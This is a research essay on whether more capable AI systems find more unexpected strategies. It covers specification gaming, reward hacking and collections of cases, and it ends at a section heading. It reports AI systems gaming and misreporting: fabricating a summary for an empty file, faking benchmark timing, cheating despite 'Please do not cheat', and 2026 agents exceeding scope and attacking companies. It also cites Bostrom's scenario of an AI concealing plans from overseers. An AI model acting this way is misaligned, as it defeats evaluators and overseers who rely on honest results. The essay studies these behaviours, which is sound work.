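# Do more capable AI systems find more inventive and unanticipated strategies? The evidence and how to measure it

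## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes achieves its goal with a strategy that nobody expected. Some of these strategies exploit mistakes in how people stated the goal, while others are sound solutions that no human had found. Many people believe that such strategies become more common, or more inventive, as AI systems grow more capable. If they are right, designers face a growing problem, because they can't write a rule against a particular behaviour until someone has thought of it.

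Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) stated the belief in a form that later studies still cite, in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. If designers misstate a task slightly, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the one they had in mind, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to get harder as systems improve. They had collected around 60 examples, which show that the behaviour happens but cannot by themselves show that it is growing.

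*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case of a gamed objective. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, had to complete a set of small tasks in separate text files. One task was to summarise an article, but its file was empty. The prompt mentioned that code would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. The model opened the scoring code, found that only the format counted, wrote a summary of an article that did not exist, and got a high score.

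The planar unit distance problem provides an example of a legitimate new solution. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, to at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) then published a simplified proof, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The solution is legitimate because the model answered the question Erdős had asked, without using a loophole.

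### Strategy, exploit and capability

A strategy is the course of action by which a system pursues a goal, described at a stated level of detail. That level can determine whether two strategies count as the same. The unit distance proof, for example, relies on number fields, which are the rational numbers enlarged by roots of polynomials. Alon and colleagues call the use of number fields to look for a counterexample "not altogether new". Erdős's own 1946 construction, a square grid, can even be read as the same method applied to one small, fixed field. They do consider it novel to let the degree of the field (roughly, how far it extends the rationals) grow without limit. So the model and Erdős used the same strategy under a coarse description and different ones under a finer description. Anyone who counts strategies, or judges whether one is new, has to fix the level first and keep it the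 same for every system in the comparison.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a simulated boat circled to collect bonus blocks instead of finishing its race. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward, though many use the two terms interchangeably. An exploit is a particular way of gaming a specification. Inventing a summary for the empty file is one exploit, and rewriting the scoring code would be another.

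The exploit rate is the share of runs in which a system attempts or carries out an exploit, and each study has its own rule for what counts. In the empty-file test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count a run if the answer passes the check and does not mention that the task description is missing. In their customer-service test, the model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences set to zero, so no single conversation can be identified as the exploit. A model that withheld the link from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones would score 20%.

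Intent is the hard part of the definition. Krakovna and colleagues place unwanted tricks and admired novelties, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, on one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes a case that is hard to classify. In a simulated airline, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted different flights. The airline does not allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. But the policy did allow a change of cabin, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights. Anthropic calls this legitimate and insightful, but adds that in other contexts a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking.

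The benchmark marked that run as a failure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count behavior as specification gaming only if it is both unintended and high-scoring, so the model had not gamed the benchmark. Whether it had gamed the airline's policy depends on the rule's purpose. The model had found a loophole if the rule was meant to hold those passengers to their flights, but not if it was meant to make people pay for flexibility, since the customer paid.

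Capability means how well a system performs intended tasks, and it must be measured separately from the behaviour under study. Otherwise, a system that games its tests will score as more capable, and capability and gaming will appear to rise together even if they are unrelated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models on text-based games, separates the two by reporting a hack-free win rate alongside the hack rate.

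A weak model may also leave an exploit alone because it cannot carry it out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw this with some models that made too little progress on the empty-file test to have any chance of gaming it. They designed their exploits to require little skill, so that the rates would reflect a model's tendency to game more than its ability. They acknowledge that such tests may fail to catch more complex gaming by the strongest models.

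### What makes a strategy inventive, and to whom it is unexpected

Runco and Jaeger (2012) set out the standard definition of creativity in psychology, which requires an idea to be both original and useful. This excludes a random string of letters, which may be new but is worthless, and a reliable textbook method, which is not original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists word the second criterion in several ways, including "effective" and "appropriate to the task at hand". By analogy, a strategy is inventive if it is new relative to a stated reference set and effective at achieving the goal.

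A strategy can be effective in this sense without being morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses creative accounting that cheats investors, and a proposal by the philosopher Paisley Livingston that a creative product need only work as a means to its end, whatever the end is worth. By that standard, an exploit can be inventive in the same sense as a proof. The made-up summary was effective because it scored well, but the strategy was not new, since people have long bluffed their way through missing material.

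In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who had it, however many others had it before, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had it before. Newton's calculus would be P-creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. P-novelty and H-novelty refer to novelty alone, whether or not the idea is useful.

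Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured both kinds of novelty on ten machine-learning competitions. For P-novelty, they compared each of an agent's solutions with its own earlier attempts in the same run. For H-novelty, they compared it with the public record of human solutions, between 877 and 3,747 notebooks per competition. They scored performance separately and found that the agents' solutions were more H-novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse.

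Neither measurement quite matches Boden's idea. A technique counts as P-novel the first time an agent uses it in a run, even if it appeared thousands of times in the language model's training data. By Boden's definition, it would arguably not be new to the system. H-novelty is measured only against recorded attempts, so an agent will look original if it repeats something a competitor tried in a notebook but never published.

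Some theorists want to add surprise as a third criterion. Simonton (2012) argues for this in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, though he describes the two-criterion definition as by far the most common. Patent law similarly requires that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art", a phrase Boden quotes. The phrase specifies an observer, as any claim of surprise must, because a strategy is unanticipated only relative to somebody who gave it little or no probability beforehand. The people who wrote the benchmark did not anticipate the airline upgrade, but a travel agent might have suggested it at once.

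The unit distance result shows how much the choice of observer matters. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says that the best minds in combinatorics believed Erdős's conjecture for eighty years. Alon and colleagues, who work in the field, write more cautiously that "perhaps most experts" believed it. An observer from that majority would have given a counterexample a low probability. Someone who had already tried to build one from number fields would presumably have given it a higher probability, and might have been less surprised by the method than by its success.

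Observers also learn from published results. Once a strategy appears in print, designers can add it to their lists, and it no longer surprises anyone who has read the paper. An observer therefore has to record a prediction before the run, ideally as a probability, which can then be scored by its surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability). Novelty and surprise also need separate measurements, because a designer who has not kept up with the literature can fail to foresee a well-known trick, and a good forecaster can foresee a strategy that no system has yet used.

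### Four claims in one

With these terms, the popular belief divides into four claims about what happens as capability rises:

1. The exploit rate rises. Systems game their objectives in a larger share of runs.

2. The repertoire widens. Over many runs, a system shows more distinct kinds of strategy.

3. The strategies that work become more novel, relative to a stated reference set.

4. Observers foresee fewer of the strategies.

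The exploit rate covers only gaming, while the other three also apply to legitimate solutions. All four could rise together, but the definitions don't require it. An invented example shows how far they can diverge. Two systems each attempt the same tasks 1,000 times. Beforehand, the designers list every way of gaming the tasks that they can think of.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
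| Runs with gaming | 100 | 20 |
| Exploit rate | 10% | 2% |
| Distinct ways of gaming | 2 | 10 |
| Ways missing from the designers' list | 0 | 4 |

Suppose system A exploits loopholes five times as often as system B, but B exploits five times as many different loopholes, including four that its designers did not foresee. If B is the more capable successor of A, a team that tracks only the exploit rate will report that the problem has shrunk by four fifths. But if the designers close every loophole they foresaw, B will still have four that work, while A will have none unless it finds a new one.

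B's repertoire is probably also larger than the table shows. Its 20 gaming runs cover ten ways, an average of two runs each, so another thousand runs could well turn up an eleventh. A's 100 gaming runs used only two ways. Such counts grow with the number of runs, so repertoires can be compared fairly only when both systems had equal opportunity. The counts also can't establish H-novelty, because all four unlisted ways might be in a published catalogue that the designers never read.

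Most published figures measure only the exploit rate, not the other three quantities. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of language models that use software tools, is typical. Its main result is a range of exploit rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also lists each model's dominant categories of exploit. This partly describes a repertoire, but it leaves out rare ways of gaming, such as one that turned up once in a thousand runs, as some of B's may have.

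Even the rates are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate, such as passing the visible tests without solving the problem and tampering with the test environment. It recommends that studies report details such as the number of independent runs and the rule for judging an exploit, and it does not infer a general effect of scale from rates across models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model's hack rate in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, and that rates varied widely even between planted bugs of the same type.

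The other three quantities are missing partly because of how researchers build the tests. Many tests rely on planted loopholes, which are weaknesses that the designers add so that software can detect their use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this across 21 games with four types of hack. This method makes hacks easy to count, and the counts are fairly reliable. But the software detects only exploits that the designers foresaw, so a hack rate measured this way can rise or fall with capability while unforeseen exploits go uncounted.

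## Reasons to expect more inventive strategies, and reasons not to

The usual reason for expecting more capable systems to find more unexpected strategies is an argument about search. It has four steps:

1. Designers can list only some of the routes to a high score.

2. A more capable system searches more of the routes.

3. Some of the unlisted routes score higher than the listed ones.

4. The system takes the highest-scoring route it finds.

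If all four hold, a more capable system will more often use a strategy that its designers never considered. The argument applies to both exploits and sound solutions, because it doesn't depend on whether the designers would approve. The texts behind it rely mostly on chess programs and imagined superintelligences, so its prediction still needs testing.

### A predictable win from unpredictable moves

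The outcome of a system's actions may be predictable even when nobody can foresee the actions themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a blog post of 24 October 2008. Yampolskiy (2019) quotes the passage in *Unpredictability of AI*.

IBM's chess program Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*. A weaker player can be confident of losing to it but can't predict exactly where it will move, because anyone who could do that would play just as well by copying the predicted moves.

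Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, explains how both can be true by imagining a second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, you give every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue.

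If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad move at random, and your chances of winning improve. Deep Blue makes such a move only if the move scores higher in its calculations than every alternative, including the one you thought best. You have probably underrated the move, so your chances get worse.

Past results can also predict a win without any knowledge of how a player chooses moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character says that 40–60 odds against a player rated 2400 would require a rating of 2330, and the formula does give 40% for that 70-point gap. For larger gaps, the result is close to certain. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to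 the Machines?*, Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player as of 2023, has no practical chance of beating the program Stockfish on a phone.

This concerns only whether observers foresee a system's actions, and it shows that a gap exists, but not that the gap keeps growing. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a post on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he plays chess too badly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster and would forecast the same moves for both. If he gave each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, his surprisal would be about 4.3 bits per move for either player. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between system and observer, but he offers no measurements, and the chess example doesn't fit this rule.

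Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. But the proof rules out only accurate prediction of every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. It also can't show that each improvement in a system makes it harder to predict.

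Predictability also depends on the level of description. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict in full detail without running them. Some of these processes can be predicted at a coarser level. Similarly, a designer might foresee that a model will tamper with its scoring code without foreseeing which line it will change.

### Why designers' lists are incomplete

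Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out the search argument semi-formally. A programmer wants a system to maximise an objective *U*, and considers a set of possible policies. Of these, policy π₁ has the highest expected *U*. It also does well by *V*, the programmer's own standard of what is good, so the programmer concludes that building the system is a good idea. But the system searches a larger set, which contains a policy π₀ that the programmer never considered, with

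E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁].

The system will then choose π₀, however badly it does by *V*.

Arbital's example is a talk that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave in 2009. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data over time, and he expected this to motivate science and art. During questions, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build devices that encrypt regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing, so the AI would make a huge gain without doing any science. The example supports the claim that designers miss strategies, but a human audience member was able to find this one.

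Arbital suggests that people miss such routes because they look for normal options that they would like. John Danaher, outlining the philosopher Nick Bostrom's views for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly blames innate and learned biases and filters, which an AI may lack.

There are also too many possible strategies for designers to list them all. They can list every legal move in chess, but Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives ways to win a real game without playing well, such as bribing the opponent with candy or switching pieces while the opponent isn't looking.

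How many of these tricks matter depends on what the system can access. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, compares a novice with a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. If the program had a robot arm, the novice couldn't rule that out. So if developers give newer systems more tools and wider access, exploits could become more varied even if search doesn't improve.

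In well-understood domains, designers may be able to list nearly everything that matters. Yampolskiy quotes the example of chemistry, whose rules people know well enough to doubt that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that physics constrains energy production so tightly that a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered.

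That may be true at a coarse level of description. People have considered fusion power, but a working reactor could still depend on many ideas that nobody has had. In Yudkowsky's own example, people in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they could not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. A designer reviewing a strategy of that kind would not recognise that it could work, even if somebody put it on the list.

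### Whether stronger search finds more

The formal argument compares a designer's options with a system's. It supports a trend towards more inventive strategies only if the system's options grow with its capability. Arbital describes this case as a "context disaster", in which the system can reach only a small set of policies during development and can reach the policy π₀ only after it becomes more capable. Its good behaviour in testing is therefore not evidence of what it will do once π₀ is available.

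*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and making money, and it gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

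More intelligence does not always lead to better strategies, however. The research group AI Impacts contrasts three games. Almost everyone learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so extra skill is useless. Humans are far from the best possible play at chess, so there is room to improve. Pinball is so hard to predict that no intelligent being could play it well. The group's *You can't predict a game of pinball* explains that the ball's chaotic motion amplifies microscopic uncertainties, which more thinking can't remove. A very capable system might do better to look for a way to change the score counter instead.

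Stronger search may also lead to fewer strategies, because good solutions can converge. In tic-tac-toe, weak players lose in many ways, while perfect players all avoid the same mistakes. Engineering may work similarly. Arbital gives the example of people who find an alien machine and recognise its metal pipes as a stable, optimal mechanical solution without knowing the machine's purpose. If a problem has one best solution, a strong system might go straight to it, while a weak one might try a dozen flawed alternatives. In some tests of working solutions, novelty falls as models grow.

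Convergence is compatible with invention, though, because the best solution may be one that no human has found. The first system to reach it will then be inventive, and its successors will repeat it. The argument for convergence also applies only where one solution is clearly best. If a program can be designed in many equally good ways, strong systems have no reason to converge on one design.

A system can also surprise people without being more capable than they are. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might search a part of the space that humans have difficulty handling while being less competent overall, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. If so, the anecdotes show that AI systems search differently from people, which would be true of weak systems too.

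### When a system no longer needs an exploit

Bostrom calls the sponsor's fate perverse instantiation, which EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. In his example, the electrodes score higher than anything the AI could achieve honestly. Many real objectives, however, have a maximum score. If a programming task is complete when all the tests pass, a system that can write a correct program cannot raise its score by tampering with the tests. On such tasks, higher capability could make exploits easier to find but less useful.

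A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these two effects could combine. Suppose that 1 route in 1,000 is an exploit missing from the designers' list, and that a system examines *n* routes picked at random. The chance that none is an exploit is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. Suppose also that the system uses an exploit only when its honest attempt at the task fails, and that systems with stronger search fail less often. The exploit rate is then the chance that the honest attempt fails multiplied by the chance of finding an exploit.

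| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes searched (*n*) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of finding an unlisted exploit | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of honest failure | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Exploit rate | 8% | 32% | 5% |
| Exploit rate if tasks get harder and honest failure stays at 50% | 5% | 32% | 50% |
| Exploit rate if the system uses every exploit it finds | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |

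The ability to find exploits rises with capability, but the use of exploits rises and then falls. The strong system games its tasks less often than the weak one, even though it finds an average of ten exploits per run and the weak system finds only one in every ten runs. Among runs where honest work failed, however, the share that end in an exploit rises from 9.5% for the weak system to 63% for the intermediate one and nearly 100% for the strong one.

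The fall in the exploit rate also depends on the tasks staying the same. People tend to give better systems harder work, and if the tasks get harder just fast enough that honest attempts still fail 50% of the time, the exploit rate never falls. Greater capability also can't help when a task has no honest solution. In the empty-file test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran, even a more capable model could not have summarised the article, because it did not exist.

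The model is crude in other ways. Real systems don't pick routes at random, and hard tasks may offer more or fewer exploits than easy ones. A system might also use an exploit because it is quicker than doing the task as intended, especially if speed affects the score. The last row of the table covers the extreme case, in which the system uses an exploit whenever it finds one.

Bostrom expects the opposite pattern, that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He imagines years in which better driverless cars have fewer accidents and people conclude that smarter AI is safer, until a system becomes capable enough to find a strategy like the electrodes. The patterns differ because the model assumes that honest work eventually earns the maximum score, whereas in Bostrom's example there is always more happiness to produce, so an exploit can beat even excellent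 honest work. Bostrom adds that an AI might conceal such an idea until nobody could stop it, in which case tests would show a low exploit rate until then.

### Whether the system takes the route it finds

The last step of the search argument is that a system uses the highest-scoring strategy it finds. Bostrom assumes this outright. He grants that the sponsor might not have wanted the electrodes, but says the AI will implant them if that best achieves its goal as specified.

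Today's language models give some reason to doubt the assumption. A capable model can tell that a request to make people smile is not a request to paralyse their faces, and a more capable one should understand vaguer requests too. If models act on that understanding, misstated objectives will matter less as models improve.

But a system can understand an intention without acting on it. Its behavior depends on whether training has led it to do what people mean or to get a high score. If it has learned to get a high score, a better understanding of people could help it find answers that fool whoever grades them. Arbital also warns against relying on objectives learned from data instead of written by a programmer. A large, complicated learned objective can still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after a gain in capability.

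Developers can also train a system not to use exploits. In the model above, if training cut the middling system's use of exploits by 90%, its exploit rate would fall from 32% to about 3%. But developers can penalise only what they or their software can detect. Arbital calls the likely result the "nearest unblocked strategy", because when a penalty rules out one bad policy, the next-best option will often be a similar policy that is still bad. Training could therefore lower the exploit rate while leaving the exploits that designers are least likely to foresee. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

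Arbital also discusses another approach: approving a limited set of policies and keeping the system close to them, instead of letting it search everything except a blacklist. This should prevent many unforeseen exploits, but it would rule out some legitimate discoveries. A system kept close to known methods might never have found the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

### Predictions for the four claims

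The arguments differ in what they imply as capability rises, and several of them have nothing to say about some of the four claims.

| Argument | Exploit rate | Repertoire | Novelty of working strategies | Strategies that observers foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger search finds more unlisted routes | Rises | Widens | Rises | Fewer |
| Weaker players can't predict stronger ones | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Fewer exact actions, until the system is far ahead of the observer |
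| A capable system suddenly finds a better route (Bostrom) | Low, then jumps | No prediction | Rises at the jump | Fewer at the jump |
| Strong systems converge on one best solution | Depends on whether that solution is an exploit | Narrows | Falls once the solution is known | More, once the solution is known |
| Strong systems understand and follow the intention | Falls | Fewer kinds of exploit | No prediction | Fewer unforeseen exploits |
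| Developers train systems not to exploit | Falls | Loses known exploits, may gain variants | May rise among the remaining exploits | Fewer of the remaining exploits |
| Strong systems no longer need exploits | Rises, then falls | More exploits available, perhaps fewer used | No prediction | No prediction |

A falling exploit rate would therefore do little to show which argument is right. It could mean that systems follow intentions better, that training has removed the known exploits, or that honest work now succeeds on the tasks in the test. It would also be consistent with the early part of Bostrom's story. The repertoire of strategies is more informative, because stronger search should widen it and convergence should narrow it. But the test has to allow more than one good solution, or its results will favor convergence whether or not that argument is right.

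## Collected cases of surprising behaviour

Much of the belief that AI systems behave in surprising ways comes from stories researchers have told each other, many of which predate any measurement of exploit rates. Several collections of these stories exist, and what they can prove depends on how people gathered the stories.

### The main collections

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a widely used list of specification gaming examples in April 2018, with 30 cases drawn mostly from earlier lists. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it counts as specification gaming. She leaves out solutions that are just poor or just surprising, so a valid new solution would not qualify, however surprising.

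The list doubled in two years, reaching around 60 examples by April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues wrote DeepMind's article about it. The article discusses several causes of the behaviour, including badly chosen rewards, human judges whom a system can fool, and bugs in simulators. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a count of over 70, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives around 70. The list therefore gained only about ten cases in the four years after the article, while AI systems became much more capable.

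*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, first appeared in 2018. It collects stories from digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of programs or designs and keeps the ones that score best. Until then, researchers in the field had mostly shared such stories informally, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of Krakovna's list with 62 entries, takes 14 of them from Lehman's paper, so adding the collections together would count some cases twice.

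*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to Lehman's paper, and Lehman and Krakovna both helped write it. It contains 26 anecdotes, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved and the rest come from interviews and publications. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out tests that researchers staged to see whether a system would manipulate or coerce people, and prefer surprises that came up during unrelated research. The collection includes legitimate discoveries, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, as well as exploits. Dharna and colleagues hope to show that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 hand-picked cases can't show that, because nobody knows how many other projects went as expected.

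### Four older cases

*Specification Gaming Examples* summarises an early case that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. They wanted an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which produces a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio, whose output oscillated only because it picked up signals from nearby computers.

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers expected the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Designers often add intermediate rewards, a technique called reward shaping, because some goals are hard to learn from a single reward at the end. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the extra reward had changed the optimal policy.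 The circling was therefore not simply a failure to learn the course, and a better learning algorithm would probably have produced the same behaviour.

In a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. They expected the arm to raise that face by lifting the block onto the blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead. To rule this out, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, two conditions that seem obvious in hindsight.

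OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, from 2019, played in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The designers expected them to win within the laws of physics, but the agents found several ways to exploit the simulator:

- Agents moved by applying forces to themselves, so a seeker could stand on a box, grab it, and "surf" it to where a hider was.

- Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air.

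- Hiders learned to remove the ramps from the play area altogether.

- In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the designers penalised them for leaving the play area.

This case comes closer than the other three to measuring a repertoire, because one environment produced four exploits. But the only indication of how often any of them happened is the phrase "in rare cases", and Krakovna's list has no column for the number of runs.

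### METR's counts from 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) also counts the runs in which nothing unusual happened. METR is an organisation that tests how well AI models complete software and research tasks on their own. The report deals mainly with OpenAI's language model o3.

METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make cheating difficult. An early version of o3 still attempted to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set of tasks. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost instantaneous.

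The rates also varied within RE-Bench. The model cheated in a quarter of runs on one task and in all 21 runs on another. METR suggests that RE-Bench had the higher rate because the model could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Pooling the two sets gives 47 of 1,215 runs, or 3.9%, which doesn't represent the rate in either set. If METR had run HCAST twice as often, the pooled rate would have fallen to about 2.4% with no change in the model's behaviour.

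Even these counts depend on how METR searched. On RE-Bench, its staff read unusually high-scoring runs, and then every run on the three kinds of task where they had found cheating. Searching for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where perfect scores are common, so they had another language model flag suspicious runs for them to check. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and confirmed five cases of cheating. Both methods caught the same two, the language model alone caught another two, and the search for high scores alone caught one. Both may have missed others, and METR warns that its totals could be a significant underestimate.

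The totals also depend on what counts as cheating. In many runs of one task, the agent wrongly assumed that the answers to programming contest questions were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but isn't sure that trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. Excluding these attempts would have given a lower rate for the same runs.

METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of what people intended and so could not have known that it was gaming anything. After o3 planned the graphics-chip exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts with the original prompt, and in 80% again when METR added "Please do not cheat". These results support the earlier objection that a system can understand an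 intention without acting on it.

The report has much less information about whether cheating rises with capability. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured the overall frequency across models.

### Incidents during tests in 2026

In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted outside their permitted scope during tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists many of the year's cases. The Qwen team found agents trying to get around a restriction it had imposed. Anthropic investigated three real-world incidents that arose from its own cybersecurity evaluations. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.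 METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August.

Rogero argues from such cases that exploits become more sophisticated as models become more capable, progressing from the circling boat to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated attacks. Rogero says the results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, although METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same setup.

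The cases show that recent systems can carry out much longer and more complicated exploits than the CoastRunners agent could. But they don't show how much of the difference comes from capability, because the systems' access changed as well. The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat around a course, whereas a modern agent may be able to write code and use the internet. Even a more capable agent could not have attacked a company if all it could do was steer the boat, and a weaker agent with modern access might have carried out some of the recent exploits.

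The choice of examples also makes the progression look neater than it was. Bird and Layzell's radio came 14 years before the boat that circles for points and is at least as strange.

Coordinated incidents are also hard to count. If many agents took part in a single attack, a list might count it as one case or as one case per agent. The agents influenced each other, so their actions aren't independent evidence of how often an agent would take part in such an attack on its own.

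### What a list of cases can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible. The hide-and-seek experiment, for example, showed that agents trained in a simulator don't always respect the physics its designers had in mind. Most people can suggest a fix for one loophole once they hear about it, but a list of 50 makes it hard to believe that designers will think of every fix in advance.

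The list can't show whether the behaviour is becoming more common, because the number of cases depends on how much people use the systems. Suppose an early system games its objective in 2% of 1,000 runs, and its successor does so in 0.1% of 100,000 runs. The early system produces 20 cases and the successor produces 100, even though the successor games its objective one-twentieth as often.

Most cases also never reach a list. Somebody has to notice the exploit, write it up and submit it, so the expected length of the list is

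listed cases = runs × exploit rate × share of exploits that reach the list.

The table continues the example with invented shares.

| | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Exploit rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cases that occur | 20 | 100 |
| Cases listed if 10% reach the list each time | 2 | 10 |
| Cases listed if the share rises from 10% to 50% | 2 | 50 |

In the last row, extra attention turns a fivefold increase into a twenty-five-fold one. The dates on Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, suggest that attention matters in practice. Of its 62 entries, 7 cite a source from 2017, 16 from 2018, 10 from 2019, and only one from any later year. Krakovna launched the list and Lehman's paper appeared in 2018, so the peak that year and the drop afterwards may reflect attention rather than how often specification gaming occurred.

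People are also more likely to retell an entertaining case, such as a robot flipping a Lego block, than the hundredth case of a program faking a test result. METR's 47 runs with cheating would probably make only a few entries on a list of distinct examples, even if METR added many more. This may partly explain why Krakovna's list grew so slowly after 2020.

People could also notice a smaller share of exploits as systems improve. METR expects that clever optimisations will become harder to tell from hacks as models become more capable. If so, a list of collected cases could grow more slowly while the exploit rate rises.

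The collections are no better at testing the other three claims. They pool cases from many systems, so they can't show whether any one system's repertoire widens as it becomes more capable. At least nine of the 62 entries would also count as a single strategy if described coarsely, because they all exploit errors in simulated physics.

The list also doesn't compare strategies with earlier ones or record what the designers predicted. Designers who say afterwards that a strategy surprised them may have considered it and ruled it out, or they may never have thought about how the system might misbehave, and these are very different failures of prediction.

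### Simple programs also surprised their makers

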